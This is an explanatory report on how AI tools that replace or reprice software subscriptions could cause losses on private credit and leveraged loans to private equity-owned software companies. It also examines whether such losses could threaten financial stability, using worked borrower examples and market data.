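# How AI disruption of software companies could affect financial stability

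## What are software loans, and when would losses on them threaten the financial system?

A software loan is a loan to a company whose main business is selling software. The loans that worry financial authorities go mostly to firms that are owned by private equity investors and already heavily in debt. Many of these borrowers sell software as a service (SaaS), where customers pay a subscription, often per user, for a program that runs on the seller's servers. Investment funds hold far more of this debt than banks do. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), software has become the largest sector in private credit, the market in which companies negotiate loans directly with lenders that are not banks.

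The loans drew little public attention until early 2026. Software companies' share prices fell by almost 30 percent between October 2025 and February 2026 as investors began to fear that AI tools would replace some software subscriptions and push down the price of others, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In the first quarter of 2026, investors in several private credit funds asked to withdraw far more money than the funds' quarterly limits allowed.

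### How a buyout puts debt on a software company

A private equity firm buys companies partly with its investors' money and partly with borrowed money, and sells them some years later. The company it buys, rather than the private equity firm, owes the debt.

Suppose a software company has EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) of $40 million a year. A private equity firm buys it for $500 million, using $300 million from the firm's investors and $200 million from lenders. The company's leverage, its debt divided by its EBITDA, is 5. The loan has a floating interest rate, equal to a benchmark rate plus a fixed margin called the spread. With the benchmark at 4 percent and a spread of 5 percentage points, the company pays $18 million a year in interest. Its interest coverage, EBITDA divided by cash interest, is about 2.2.

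Those ratios are typical. Federal Reserve Board economists Banegas, Castelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* that private credit loans made in 2025 had median leverage of 5.0, average interest coverage of 2.2, a median spread of 5 percentage points and a median term of five years.

Debt raises the owner's return when the company gains value. If the private equity firm sells the company for $700 million and the debt is still $200 million, it keeps $500 million, a gain of 67 percent on the $300 million it invested. A buyer who had paid entirely in cash would have gained 40 percent. If the company sells for only $300 million, the firm loses two-thirds of its money, but the lenders are still repaid in full. The owner's stake cushions the lenders, who start to lose money only when the company is worth less than $200 million.

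How safe that cushion looks depends on how steady the company's income is, and software companies' income seemed unusually steady. A software company has code, contracts and staff instead of the machines and buildings that a lender could seize from a manufacturer. Doerr (2026), in *Financing the digital economy*, writes that private credit helped finance the digital shift after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets like these. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026), in *AI disruption in private credit*, write that recurring subscription revenue, high margins and low capital needs attracted direct lenders. Serving an additional user costs the seller very little, and the company can pay its interest without first spending much on equipment. Customers also tended to stay. A hospital that keeps its patient records in one program must move the data and retrain its staff to leave,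 and lenders counted on these switching costs to keep renewals high.

Some lenders went further and made recurring revenue loans, which they sized by annual subscription revenue because the borrower had little or no EBITDA. These loans make sense if customers keep renewing and the company can later turn its revenue into profit. Other software loans depend on the same assumptions, but to a lesser degree.

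### Who makes the loans, and with whose money

Software companies borrow in two markets. In the leveraged loan market, banks arrange a loan to an already indebted company and sell it in pieces to many investors, who can trade it. In private credit, one lender or a small group negotiates the loan and usually keeps it until it falls due. Leveraged loans therefore have daily market prices. Private credit lenders value their loans with internal or third-party models, generally once a quarter.

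The private credit borrowers are smaller and more indebted than the leveraged loan borrowers. Banegas and colleagues put their median revenue at $223 million, compared with $902 million for leveraged loan borrowers. Median leverage among the leveraged loan borrowers was 3.2.

Several kinds of funds and other vehicles supply the money in these markets. Their effect on financial stability depends on whose money they lend and how quickly its owners can get it back.

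| Lender | Who supplies the money | Can investors withdraw? | Who values the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private debt fund | Pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds | No, not for five to ten years | The manager, usually quarterly |
| Listed business development company (BDC) | Mostly individual investors | No, but they can sell their shares on an exchange | The manager, quarterly |
| Non-traded (perpetual) BDC | Wealthy individuals and some institutions | Usually up to 5 percent of the fund per quarter, at the manager's discretion | The manager, at least quarterly |
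| Interval fund | Mostly individual investors | Yes, within limits, at set intervals | The manager, using models |
| Collateralized loan obligation (CLO) | Mostly institutions | No, but they can sell their notes | The market for leveraged loans; models for private credit |
| Loan mutual fund | Individuals and institutions | Yes, on any business day | The market, daily |

Private debt funds and BDCs together make up about 90 percent of US private credit. A private debt fund is usually a partnership. Investors commit a sum at the outset, and the manager draws on it as lending opportunities arise. The lock-up typically lasts five to seven years according to the New York Fed's *NBFIs in Focus* (2025), and seven to ten according to the Federal Reserve. During that time, an investor worried by news about software cannot withdraw money from the fund, but may be able to sell the stake to someone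 else.

Congress created BDCs in 1980 to channel money to small and mid-sized firms. They fall under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the law that governs US investment funds, and must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and disclose their holdings loan by loan every quarter. Avalos and colleagues count about 170 BDCs, with some $550 billion in assets, at the end of 2025. Much of what outsiders know about private credit comes from these filings, because other private credit funds disclose far less. BDCs must also pay out at least 90 percent of their income to shareholders, which leaves them little retained profit to absorb losses.

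The law caps a BDC's debt at twice its equity. Congress raised the cap from one times equity in 2018 for funds whose shareholders or directors approve. At the limit, a BDC with $100 million of equity borrows $200 million and holds $300 million of loans. If those loans lose a tenth of their value, equity drops to $70 million, the ratio of debt to equity rises to almost 2.9, and the fund cannot take on new debt until the ratio is back within the cap. Most BDCs keep their debt well below the cap for this reason.

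Listed BDCs never have to give investors their money back. Investors who want to leave sell their shares on an exchange, where the price can fall well below net asset value (NAV), the manager's valuation of the fund's assets minus its debts. Non-traded BDCs have no exchange on which investors can sell, so they offer to buy back shares. Most have said they intend to limit these purchases to 5 percent of NAV per quarter, though their managers may accept more or none. Interval funds have less freedom because they must meet withdrawal requests up to a limit of at least 5 percent. Non-traded BDCs and interval funds are usually called semi-liquid funds because they let investors withdraw limited amounts while holding loans that they cannot sell quickly.

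A CLO buys a pool of loans and pays for it by issuing notes of different seniority. Interest and repayments from the pool go to the most senior notes first, and the most junior investors bear the first losses. Most CLOs buy leveraged loans, but middle-market CLOs buy private credit. Holders cannot demand early repayment from the CLO, so frightened investors cannot pull their money out of it. Loan mutual funds, by contrast, allow withdrawals every day, even though the sale of a leveraged loan can take more than a week to complete.

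### How large the markets are

Banegas and colleagues estimate that US private credit and leveraged loans each totaled about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Together, the two make up around 45 percent of all lending to privately held nonfinancial US companies. Their leveraged loan figure excludes loans to publicly traded companies. The Federal Reserve's total for leveraged loans held by institutional investors was $1.55 trillion on the same date.

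Many published figures for private credit are much larger, some because they cover the whole world. Berrospide, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bank Lending to Private Credit*, counted $1.34 trillion in the United States in mid-2024 and nearly $2 trillion globally. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, estimated a global total of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the end of 2024 in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). The report counts only direct lending by nonbanks to medium-sized companies, but its range is still wide because FSB members collect different data.

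The figure of $3.5 trillion comes from the Alternative Credit Council (ACC), a trade body for private credit managers, and is also a global total for the end of 2024. The ACC's *Financing the Economy 2025* (2025) counts loans to companies and loans against real estate, infrastructure and other assets. It also counts the funds' own borrowing facilities and money that investors have promised but managers have not yet lent. The 49 managers who answered the ACC's survey reported $2.09 trillion on the broadest measure and $1.25 trillion excluding uninvested and borrowed money.

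Differences in what the sources count seem to explain most of the gap between their estimates. Among the ACC's respondents, about 79 percent of the broad total had been invested, and about 60 percent of that was lending to companies. If the same proportions hold across the industry, then by this rough calculation about $1.7 trillion of the $3.5 trillion is corporate lending worldwide, which is within the FSB's range. The narrower figures are a better base for estimating losses on software loans. The broad total also includes promised money that managers have not yet drawn, which cannot be lost to default, and loans against assets such as warehouses, which do not depend on software subscriptions. *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) covers the Federal Reserve's work to add private credit to its official record of who owes what to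 whom.

### When a loss becomes systemic

In most years, lenders lose money on some industry and the financial system keeps working. The Federal Reserve defines a financial system as stable when banks, other lenders and markets can provide households, communities and businesses with the financing they need, even after a shock. Systemic risk is the risk that losses or withdrawals impair the system's ability to lend and make payments, and thereby harm the wider economy.

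Whether a loss threatens the financial system depends on more than its size. US public equities were worth about $83 trillion at the end of 2025, so a 1 percent fall in the stock market, which happens many times a year, erases about $830 billion. That is more than half of all US private credit, yet such a fall normally doesn't make it harder for anyone to get a loan, because shareholders bear the loss and few of them are left with debts they cannot repay.

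A useful test is therefore whether borrowers outside the software industry can still get credit. Suppose software loans go bad and pension funds earn less than they hoped, but a sound machinery maker can still borrow on much the same terms. That is an ordinary sector loss, even if it is painful for the people who bear it. If the machinery maker cannot renew its loan because its lender is short of cash or capital, the loss has begun to turn systemic. How systemic it becomes depends on how many such firms there are and whether other lenders step in.

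Many outcomes fall between those cases. Among firms that had borrowed since 2020, Banegas and colleagues found that 57 percent of the smaller ones had only ever used private credit, compared with 16 percent of the larger ones. A retreat by private credit funds could therefore squeeze many small companies while banks stayed healthy. That would harm the economy but would not by itself amount to a financial crisis.

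Some market participants think private credit makes the financial system safer. Their argument, as the New York Fed summarizes it, is that these lenders use modest leverage, most of their investors cannot withdraw quickly, and the lenders can relax a loan's terms to keep a struggling borrower out of default. Others worry that fast growth has loosened lending standards and that layers of borrowing are hard to see from outside. Nonbank lenders also cannot get emergency cash from the central bank. The FSB adds that private credit at its present size has never been through a long downturn, so neither side has much past evidence to support its view. They disagree mainly about how strong four amplifiers would be.

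One is borrowing by the lenders themselves. The Federal Reserve puts the gross assets of perpetual BDCs at $306 billion and their net assets at $161 billion, which implies about 90 cents of debt for each dollar of equity. With that much debt, a 10 percent fall in the value of the loans would reduce investors' net assets by 19 percent. Private debt funds tend to borrow less. The ACC's respondents reported average debt of 43 percent of net assets in their largest corporate lending funds, though these are the industry's own figures. Banks, by comparison, typically fund around nine-tenths of their assets with deposits and other debt. The fund's debt comes on top of the software company's own, and some investors also borrow to buy into the fund.

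Withdrawals can do damage even when the eventual losses on loans are small. If a manager still values loans at last quarter's price after their true value has fallen, investors who leave early are paid too much and those who stay bear the difference, so each investor has a reason to withdraw before the others. Semi-liquid funds, where this can happen, held $241 billion of net assets in the second half of 2025, or about 20 percent of the net assets in private credit vehicles. Investors cannot withdraw the rest on demand.

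Forced sales spread losses from one lender to others. When a fund that must raise cash quickly sells loans at a low price, that price is evidence of what similar loans are worth. Other funds then have to mark down their own holdings, including loans whose borrowers have never missed a payment. Private credit loans rarely trade, so a fund that needed cash quickly would probably sell its leveraged loans first, which would push down prices in that market.

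Links to banks and insurers are the last amplifier. *Measuring Counterparty Exposures to Private Credit* (Berg and Lee, 2026), a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, separates the institutions that lend to private credit funds from those that invest in them. Banks are among the main lenders. They also provide credit lines directly to many of the companies that borrow from the funds, so a downturn in software could cause them losses on both kinds of lending. Insurers and pension funds are among the main investors, and private equity groups have been buying life insurers. One group can now own a software company, manage the fund that lends to it, and control an insurer that invests policyholders' money in the fund.

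## How could AI reduce what software companies earn?

Losses spread through those links only if software companies earn less than their lenders expected. A company's earnings (EBITDA) can fall even if it keeps all its customers, because they may pay for fewer users or negotiate a lower price, or each subscription may cost more to run.

### How AI can cut into revenue and margins

An AI tool can replace a software product by doing the same job. A marketing team that subscribes to a program for drafting advertisements, for example, can ask a general chatbot for the drafts and cancel the subscription. Coding assistants, which help programmers write software, show how fast users can switch. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came first and had 20 million users. Rival tools from Anthropic and OpenAI launched in mid-2025, and within six months Copilot's daily installs had peaked and started to fall, according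 to the venture investor Tunguz (2026) in *The Sword of Damocles in Software*. The counts cover installs in one code editor and don't measure revenue. Copilot was itself an AI product, so selling AI does not guarantee that a company will keep its users.

Customers can also build the program themselves. Most have chosen not to, because a custom program took a team of engineers months to write and then needed maintenance for as long as anyone used it. Building becomes more practical if AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do most of the coding. A firm that pays $300,000 a year for a fairly simple internal tool might then build a replacement. Even a believable threat to do so could be enough to win a discount at renewal.

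Cheaper development also helps new sellers. Avalos and colleagues argue that AI lowers barriers to entry in the software business, so established companies may keep their customers but earn thinner margins. A small team using AI agents can offer most of a product's features at a much lower price, and the established company then has to match that price or justify charging more.

Many software companies charge per user, so they can lose revenue when AI lets customers employ fewer people, even if those customers are happy with the product and renew their contracts. Suppose a retailer employs 200 customer service staff and pays $100 a month for each of them to use a support program, or $240,000 a year. If an AI agent handles enough enquiries that the retailer needs only 140 staff, the annual bill falls by 30 percent to $168,000. To recover the lost revenue, the seller would have to raise the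 price per user by 43 percent or find something else to charge for.

*AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (Liu, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Salesforce, the largest seller of customer relationship management software, and other sellers have introduced charges for each conversation or action an AI agent completes. These charges protect revenue, but running the agents adds a cost that older software hardly had. An agent may call a model several times for a single task, search the customer's data, use outside tools and sometimes need a person to check the result.

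Suppose a $100 subscription costs $20 to run, which leaves a gross profit of $80. The seller adds AI features that cost $15 in computing and charges $20 for them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, falls from 80 to 71 percent, but its gross profit rises to $85. If rivals give similar features away and the seller has to do the same, its gross profit falls to $65. The seller pays interest on its debt in dollars, so a thinner margin endangers its lenders mainly when it cannot charge for the computing.

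Snowflake, which stores and processes data for other companies, is so far an example of the better case. Liu reports that its gross margin on product revenue fell from 76 to 72.6 percent in the year to October 2026, partly because AI workloads are less profitable. But product revenue grew by 45 percent in that year, so gross profit still rose by more than a third.

AI can also reduce spending on software that it does not replace. A finance department with a fixed technology budget that wants to spend $1 million on AI has to cut other spending, perhaps by dropping a rarely used subscription or postponing an upgrade. Lenders told the credit rating agency KBRA that customers of their software borrowers were shifting budgets in this way, according to KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026), a March study of 495 software and technology companies.

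Software companies could also lose direct contact with their customers, though more slowly. Employees now switch between several programs during the day, but they may come to work through one AI assistant that operates the programs for them. The company that runs the assistant could then demand a share of the software companies' revenue or steer users to its own products. Salesforce has connected its sales and marketing functions to OpenAI's ChatGPT and is exploring usage charges there, though Liu found that model companies and software companies are still working out how to split the revenue.

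### What AI agents can build, and why code alone does not win customers

The seriousness of the threats from new rivals and self-built software depends partly on what AI agents can produce. In May 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, his widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 64 copies running at once at the peak. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that was not yet public.

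GitHub took about 14 and a half weeks to translate the software that runs its Copilot agent into Rust. AI agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of code, for roughly $120,000 in model charges. GitHub advertised this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub led the project but teammates built connecting software and reviewed the work. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Software companies used to think such rewrites could ruin them, but Shopify, Discord and the social network X are among those that have recently finished or started one (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*).

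A rival would find it harder to copy another company's product than these teams found it to translate their own. Both teams owned the program they were translating, so their agents had a working original to copy. Bun also had an automated test suite with about a million checks, which showed whether the new code behaved like the old. A newcomer imitating a hospital records system would have neither the code nor the tests. But agents can also build software without an original. OpenAI started one project from an empty repository. Three engineers directed the agents, and after five months the repository held about a million lines of code.

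Code therefore protects a software company much less than it used to. But customers pay for more than code. A hospital that changes its records system must move its data, retrain its staff, reconnect the laboratory and the billing office, and probably run both systems side by side for a while. It also needs someone to call when the system fails at night. If the hospital builds its own program, it has to find security holes and keep up with changes in regulation itself. Even a company that only modernizes its own code faces some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* notes that agents can finish the code in months, but that change management still determines how fast the project moves. Anthropic sells the agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate the delay.

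Copilot lost market share quickly because a programmer can install a different assistant in minutes. Most business programs are harder to replace, so as code becomes cheaper to write, their sellers will probably face pressure to lower prices at renewal before they lose customers.

### Which products are most exposed

Wang and Fischer report in *Octus Private Credit Software Analysis Reveals Almost 30% Exposure to BDCs* that business development companies (BDCs), which lend to software companies, describe software as most resilient when it has proprietary data, serves customers in regulated industries and is deeply embedded in their operations. Single-function content-creation tools without proprietary data face greater risk. BDCs have an interest in calling their own loans resilient, but their reasoning is consistent with the mechanisms described above.

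| | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| What the program does | One task, such as drafting text or assigning work | Keeps the official record of accounts, patients or payroll (a "system of record") |
| Data | Files that any AI tool could read | Data that only the seller has |
| Cost of a mistake | The user notices and corrects it | A fine, a lost payment or harm to a patient |
| Effort to leave | Open another tool | Move records, reconnect systems, retrain staff |
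| Pricing | Per user, where AI reduces staff | By use, where AI increases activity |

A software product that is hard to replace can still lose revenue. A payroll program that charges per employee, for example, earns less if its customers employ fewer people.

A large share of private credit's software lending seems to be exposed to AI disruption. Avalos and colleagues at the BIS estimate that about three quarters of BDCs' software exposure is in horizontal and workflow categories. Horizontal programs serve companies in any industry, and workflow programs route tasks and documents between people. The estimate covers productivity, application and automation tools, which they think AI could replace most directly.

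KBRA found a much smaller share, judging 165 of its 495 companies, or one third, to have relatively high AI risk. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the BIS economists measured money lent and sorted it by type of product, while KBRA counted companies and assessed each one. An accounting program sold to every industry counts as horizontal, for example, but its customers may find it very hard to leave. Three quarters is therefore better read as the share of lending that might be at risk from AI than as the share in trouble. KBRA's one third rests on its analysts' judgment, and KBRA rates many of the vehicles that hold these loans.

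In February 2026 research covering more than 2,400 mid-sized borrowers, KBRA saw AI disruption not only in software but also in health care services, professional services and media, as Alternative Credit Investor's *KBRA* reported.

### The case that AI will raise software revenue

The data provider PitchBook (2026) calls the collapse of SaaS "a false prophecy". Companies spend far more on wages than on software, and a software company whose program does an employee's work can charge part of that employee's wage instead of a licence fee. In the earlier example, the retailer no longer needs 60 of its customer service staff, and the software company loses $72,000 a year in licence fees. If each of those employees cost $50,000 a year, the retailer saves $3 million a year. A software company that supplied the AI agent and charged 5 percent of the saving would collect $150,000 a year, about twice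 what it lost.

Established companies have some advantages in that contest. They already hold the customer's data, have passed its security checks, and know how its work is done, while an outside AI company would have to do all of this first. Contracts and switching costs also give established companies time to build their own agents. If customers sign three-year contracts, a third of which come up for renewal each year, and one customer in five leaves at renewal, revenue falls by only about 7 percent in the first year.

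The argument depends on who gets the saving. A seller can charge a share of the wage bill only while its customers have no cheaper agent to use. If several capable agents were available, competition would push the price toward the cost of computing, and the retailer would keep most of the $3 million.

Some results from late 2026 support the optimists. Snowflake charges by use, so more AI activity means more revenue. Its product revenue grew 45 percent in the quarter to October, compared with 29 percent a year earlier, and this was the fourth acceleration in a row. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, signed new AI contracts worth nearly $150 million a year in its latest quarter, more than triple the amount a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Workday Q3 2027* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin rose from 28.5 to 31.4 percent, so computing costs have not hurt its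 overall profitability so far. Salesforce's AI agent product and data platform together bring in nearly $3.9 billion a year in recurring revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That is roughly 9 percent of the company's subscription and support revenue at its current rate, and some of it comes from data services rather than agents.

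Several private borrowers have also already improved their margins or revenue through AI, according to KBRA's February research, though the agency thought it too early to say whether the gains would last.

It is less clear how far a typical private equity-owned borrower can follow the large companies. Snowflake has promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud over about five years. The typical private credit borrower is far smaller and has a large debt to service, so it has much less to spend on new products. Investing early in AI does not guarantee success either. C3.ai has sold AI applications to companies for years, yet its quarterly revenue fell by about 29 percent to $53.2 million, Liu reports. In December 2026 it withdrew its annual forecast while it moved to a new product for building AI applications.

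### Expected losses and measured losses

The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2026 that AI agents could disrupt up to $234 billion of spending on business applications by 2030, about a fifth of the SaaS spending it expects on such applications that year. Liu describes this as spending at risk. Some of it could go to the same sellers under a different pricing model, and Gartner's George Brocklehurst expects the industry to change form rather than disappear. In early 2026, Tunguz (2026) judged that it was too early to see revenue erosion, even though share prices already reflected the risk.

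Retention rates are the best place to look for actual erosion in revenue from existing customers. Suppose a company's customers paid it $100 million last year. This year, some cancel or reduce their subscriptions, which lowers revenue by $12 million, while others add users or accept price increases worth $15 million. Gross retention, which counts only the losses, is 88 percent, and net retention, which also counts the additions, is 103 percent. If customers are abandoning a product, gross retention should fall first, because price increases can hold up net retention for a while.

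The evidence on gross retention is mixed. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped*, written by the consultancy Bain during the sell-off of early 2026, put the average at around 90 percent or better and concluded that software companies had largely kept their customers. But among private companies surveyed by the research firm Benchmarkit, median gross retention fell from 88 to 84 percent in 2025, according to The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%*. Even the top quarter of companies slipped, from 95 percent or more to 91. A company at 84 percent must replace $16 of every $100 of revenue each year to avoid shrinking, a third more than before. After three years it keeps $59 of the original $100, compared with $68 at the old rate. The Benchmarkit finding is the more worrying of the two because private companies resemble the borrowers in private credit more than listed ones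 do. The survey does not show how much of the fall is due to AI, and its respondents may differ from year to year.

Net retention has been falling for longer. Tunguz found that across 25 listed software companies, it declined from 125 percent in 2022 to 112 percent in 2025. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop when ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that much of it had causes other than AI. One cause Bain mentions is that most potential customers for the core products already have them. Then, in a single quarter of early 2026, the 25th percentile of net retention dropped from 106 to 101 percent.

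A quarter of 25 companies is only about six, and the ones Tunguz names face different problems. Bill.com, with net retention of 94 percent, serves small businesses in a weak economy. Zoom, at 98 percent, competes with nearly free video calls from Microsoft and Google. Asana, at 96 percent, sells a program for assigning and tracking tasks, which AI agents can plausibly imitate. Its revenue still grew by 9 percent, but only because new customers added about 13 percent of the previous year's revenue.

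Revenue at the largest companies is still growing, but more slowly. Salesforce's revenue rose 13 percent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), but $470 million came from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Liu puts growth without Informatica at about 9 percent. Salesforce forecast growth of 8 to 10 percent for the following quarter. Workday expects its subscription revenue to grow 13 percent over the full fiscal year but only 10 percent in the last quarter.

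Price increases may make such figures look stronger than they are. Gartner forecast that spending on business software would grow by 15.2 percent in 2026, and *AI Product Velocity Shock*, from the newsletter saasintelligence, cites an estimate that higher prices accounted for about 9 percentage points of that growth. The estimate is rough because it relies on a separate survey about the cost of all information technology. If it is close to right, the quantity of software that companies buy is growing much more slowly than their spending, and sellers that cannot raise prices are in a weaker position than the growth in total spending suggests.

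The evidence on private borrowers comes mostly from their lenders. In early 2026, lenders told KBRA that borrowers' main performance indicators were broadly stable but that AI was starting to have an effect. Besides the shift in budgets, they saw changes in customers' behavior, and buyers were taking longer to sign. KBRA says these trends are contributing to slower growth and could reduce margins.

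The 165 companies that KBRA considers most at risk already have some of the weakest revenue growth of any sector it follows, and an unusually high share of them have falling sales. Their results look more like those of chemical or packaging companies than of the fast-growing software businesses that lenders thought they were financing. AI may have caused part of this, but the companies may also have been weak to begin with, and the same weaknesses, such as a product with few distinctive features, may make them vulnerable to AI.

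KBRA also tracks a group of companies with recurring revenue loans. KBRA's *Recurring Revenue Loan Metrics Dashboard* (2026) put their average annual recurring revenue at $179.3 million in December 2025, down 9.1 percent from a year earlier. The July edition, KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026), put the average at $177.6 million in March 2026, down only 0.7 percent from a year earlier. Sales at the same companies are unlikely to have recovered that much in three months. The group itself changed, as smaller companies joined and five sizeable ones left, so the averages do not show whether a typical borrower is selling less than it did a year earlier.

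## How does lost revenue become a loss for lenders and their investors?

When a company loses revenue, its lenders lose nothing as long as it can still pay its interest and repay the loan on time. A hypothetical borrower illustrates how far revenue must fall before lenders lose money.

### A borrower that loses 15 percent of its revenue

A private equity firm buys a software company for $900 million. It puts in $540 million, and the company borrows the other $360 million at 9 percent. The company earns EBITDA of $60 million on revenue of $200 million. Customers then pay for fewer users and negotiate discounts, and revenue falls by 15 percent. Only a quarter of the company's costs, such as computing and sales commissions, fall in proportion to revenue. The rest, mostly salaries, stay the same.

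| $ million, except ratios | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | 170 |
| Costs | 140 | 134.75 |
| EBITDA | 60 | 35.25 |
| Annual interest | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Interest coverage | 1.85 | 1.09 |
| Debt | 360 | 360 |
| Leverage (debt divided by EBITDA) | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Value of the company | 900 (15 times EBITDA) | 282 (8 times EBITDA) |

EBITDA falls by 41 percent, nearly three times as much as revenue. The company can still pay its interest, but it has less than $3 million a year left for taxes, equipment and new products. Because the interest rate floats, a rise of one percentage point in the benchmark would raise its annual interest to $36 million, more than its EBITDA. In May 2026 Moody's warned that higher rates were possible again and would hurt floating-rate borrowers most, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have 'deferred' private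 credit stress* (2026). The owner would presumably cut costs, but restoring the old EBITDA would require cuts of about 18 percent, and a company that cuts product development may lose more customers.

The company has not missed a payment, yet its lenders would lose money if they had to sell it. At 8 times EBITDA it is worth $282 million, so they would recover about 78 percent of its debt, before legal costs. This loss requires both a fall in earnings and a fall in the multiple of earnings that buyers pay. The company would be worth $529 million if buyers still paid 15 times its reduced EBITDA, and $480 million if EBITDA had stayed at $60 million and buyers paid only 8 times. Either amount would cover the debt. AI could easily cause both falls at once, because buyers pay less for earnings that they expect to shrink.

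A drop from 15 to 8 times EBITDA, or 47 percent, is a harsh assumption. White & Case's *What the future holds for ARR lending after the SaaS-pocalypse* cites an estimate that private SaaS companies lost 20 to 35 percent of their value in a year. If the multiple fell by 35 percent, the lenders would recover about 95 percent of their loans.

The gap is wider when the loan falls due. A new lender willing to lend 5 times EBITDA would provide about $176 million, leaving the company $184 million short. The owner would have to supply that money, or the existing lenders would have to wait for it.

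The invented company is close in size to the median private credit borrower that Banegas and colleagues describe, but it has more debt, at 6 times EBITDA rather than 5, and its starting coverage of 1.85 is below their average of 2.2. Its interest rate equals their median spread plus an assumed benchmark rate of 4 percent. If its debt were 5 times EBITDA, or $300 million, the same fall in revenue would leave coverage at 1.3, and lenders would recover 94 percent.

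That comparison probably makes existing borrowers look too healthy. Banegas and colleagues' coverage figure is an average for loans made in 2025, and a few strong companies can raise an average. Median coverage among all the mid-sized borrowers that KBRA monitors was 1.5 in the fourth quarter of 2025, and a quarter of them earned less than they owed in interest. Software loans have the highest leverage and lowest coverage of the major sectors, according to Morgan Stanley analysts cited in Bloomberg Government's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026).

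A fall in revenue cuts EBITDA by a larger percentage when profit margins are lower. The invented company keeps 30 percent of its revenue as EBITDA, but the median private credit borrower kept 19.1 percent in early 2026, according to MSCI's *Fundamentals in Private Credit Showed Solid Earnings, Stubborn Leverage* (2026). At that margin, with the same mix of costs, a 15 percent fall in revenue would cut EBITDA by 63 percent. MSCI also found that the median borrower's EBITDA had grown by 7.9 percent in a year, so a fall of this kind was not yet typical across private credit.

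### What delays the loss or changes who bears it

A covenant can let lenders intervene early. Suppose the loan caps debt at 8 times EBITDA and the lenders check this every quarter. The borrower breaches the cap when its EBITDA drops below $45 million, after a revenue decline of about 9 percent. At a valuation of 8 times EBITDA, the company is then worth $360 million, the same as its debt. The lenders can demand new money from the owner or partial repayment in return for waiving the breach, or try to take control while the company is still worth as much as it owes.

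The contract's definition of EBITDA can weaken this protection. If it lets the company add $10 million of savings that it expects but has not yet made, leverage after the full 15 percent fall in revenue is 7.96, so the company passes the test and the lenders have to wait.

Covenant-lite loans have no quarterly test. Between 2023 and mid-2025, lenders recovered an average of 57 percent on senior covenant-lite loans and 66 percent on loans with regular tests, according to Moody's figures in Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Leans on Weaker Credit Safeguards, Moody's Says* (2025). Both rates were below their long-run averages of 64 and 75 percent, as InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody's says* reports. Only seven of the 79 bankruptcies and debt exchanges in the sample involved strong covenants. Companies whose lenders insisted on tests may also have differed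 in other ways, so covenants may not explain the whole gap.

Syndicated software loans had looser terms than other leveraged loans until recently. CreditSights (2026) scores loan documents from 1, the most protective of lenders, to 5, the least. New software loans were 0.36 points looser than other loans in 2024, and the gap had closed by the last quarter of 2025. The stricter terms on newer loans do not help lenders who made their loans earlier.

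Payment-in-kind (PIK) interest saves the company cash but adds to its debt. If the lenders let the invented borrower pay half its interest in kind, its cash interest drops to $16.2 million. Its interest coverage, which counts only cash interest, rises to 2.2 although the business is no healthier. The debt grows by 4.5 percent a year and reaches $411 million after three years. If the company is still worth $282 million, the lenders recover 69 percent of what it owes and never receive the $51 million of PIK interest, which they may have recorded as income. *Stress Testing Private Credit* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2025) points out that PIK interest counts toward a fund's income without bringing in any cash. A BDC, which has to pay out most of its income, may therefore need cash from elsewhere to pay its dividends.

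PIK can also be a sensible choice for a growing company that has better uses for its cash. But in *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?*, Boston Fed economists Fillat, Shen and Wang (2026) treat a rise in PIK across a lender's portfolio as a frequent sign of strain. They found that PIK use had grown since 2022 while BDCs' lending spreads narrowed, even though lenders might be expected to charge more for extra risk. One explanation they offer is that lenders are quietly restructuring loans to make them cheaper for borrowers. Competition among lenders could also have narrowed spreads.

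The company's owner can put in more money. In February 2026, KBRA called such injections the main deterrent to defaults and losses and thought that owners were still willing to make them. Investors call this support the "sponsor put", a term that the asset manager PIMCO used in April. An owner's willingness to provide it depends on what it expects its stake to be worth. To bring the invented company's debt back to 6 times EBITDA, the owner would have to repay about $149 million. If the company were valued at 8 times EBITDA, the owner's equity would then be worth $71 million, about half of what it had just put in. If buyers still paid 15 times EBITDA, the owner's stake would be worth $169 million even before it put in more money. Lenders can therefore count on owners least when valuations have fallen across the whole industry. An owner that hopes for a recovery may still cover a few months'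 interest to keep control.

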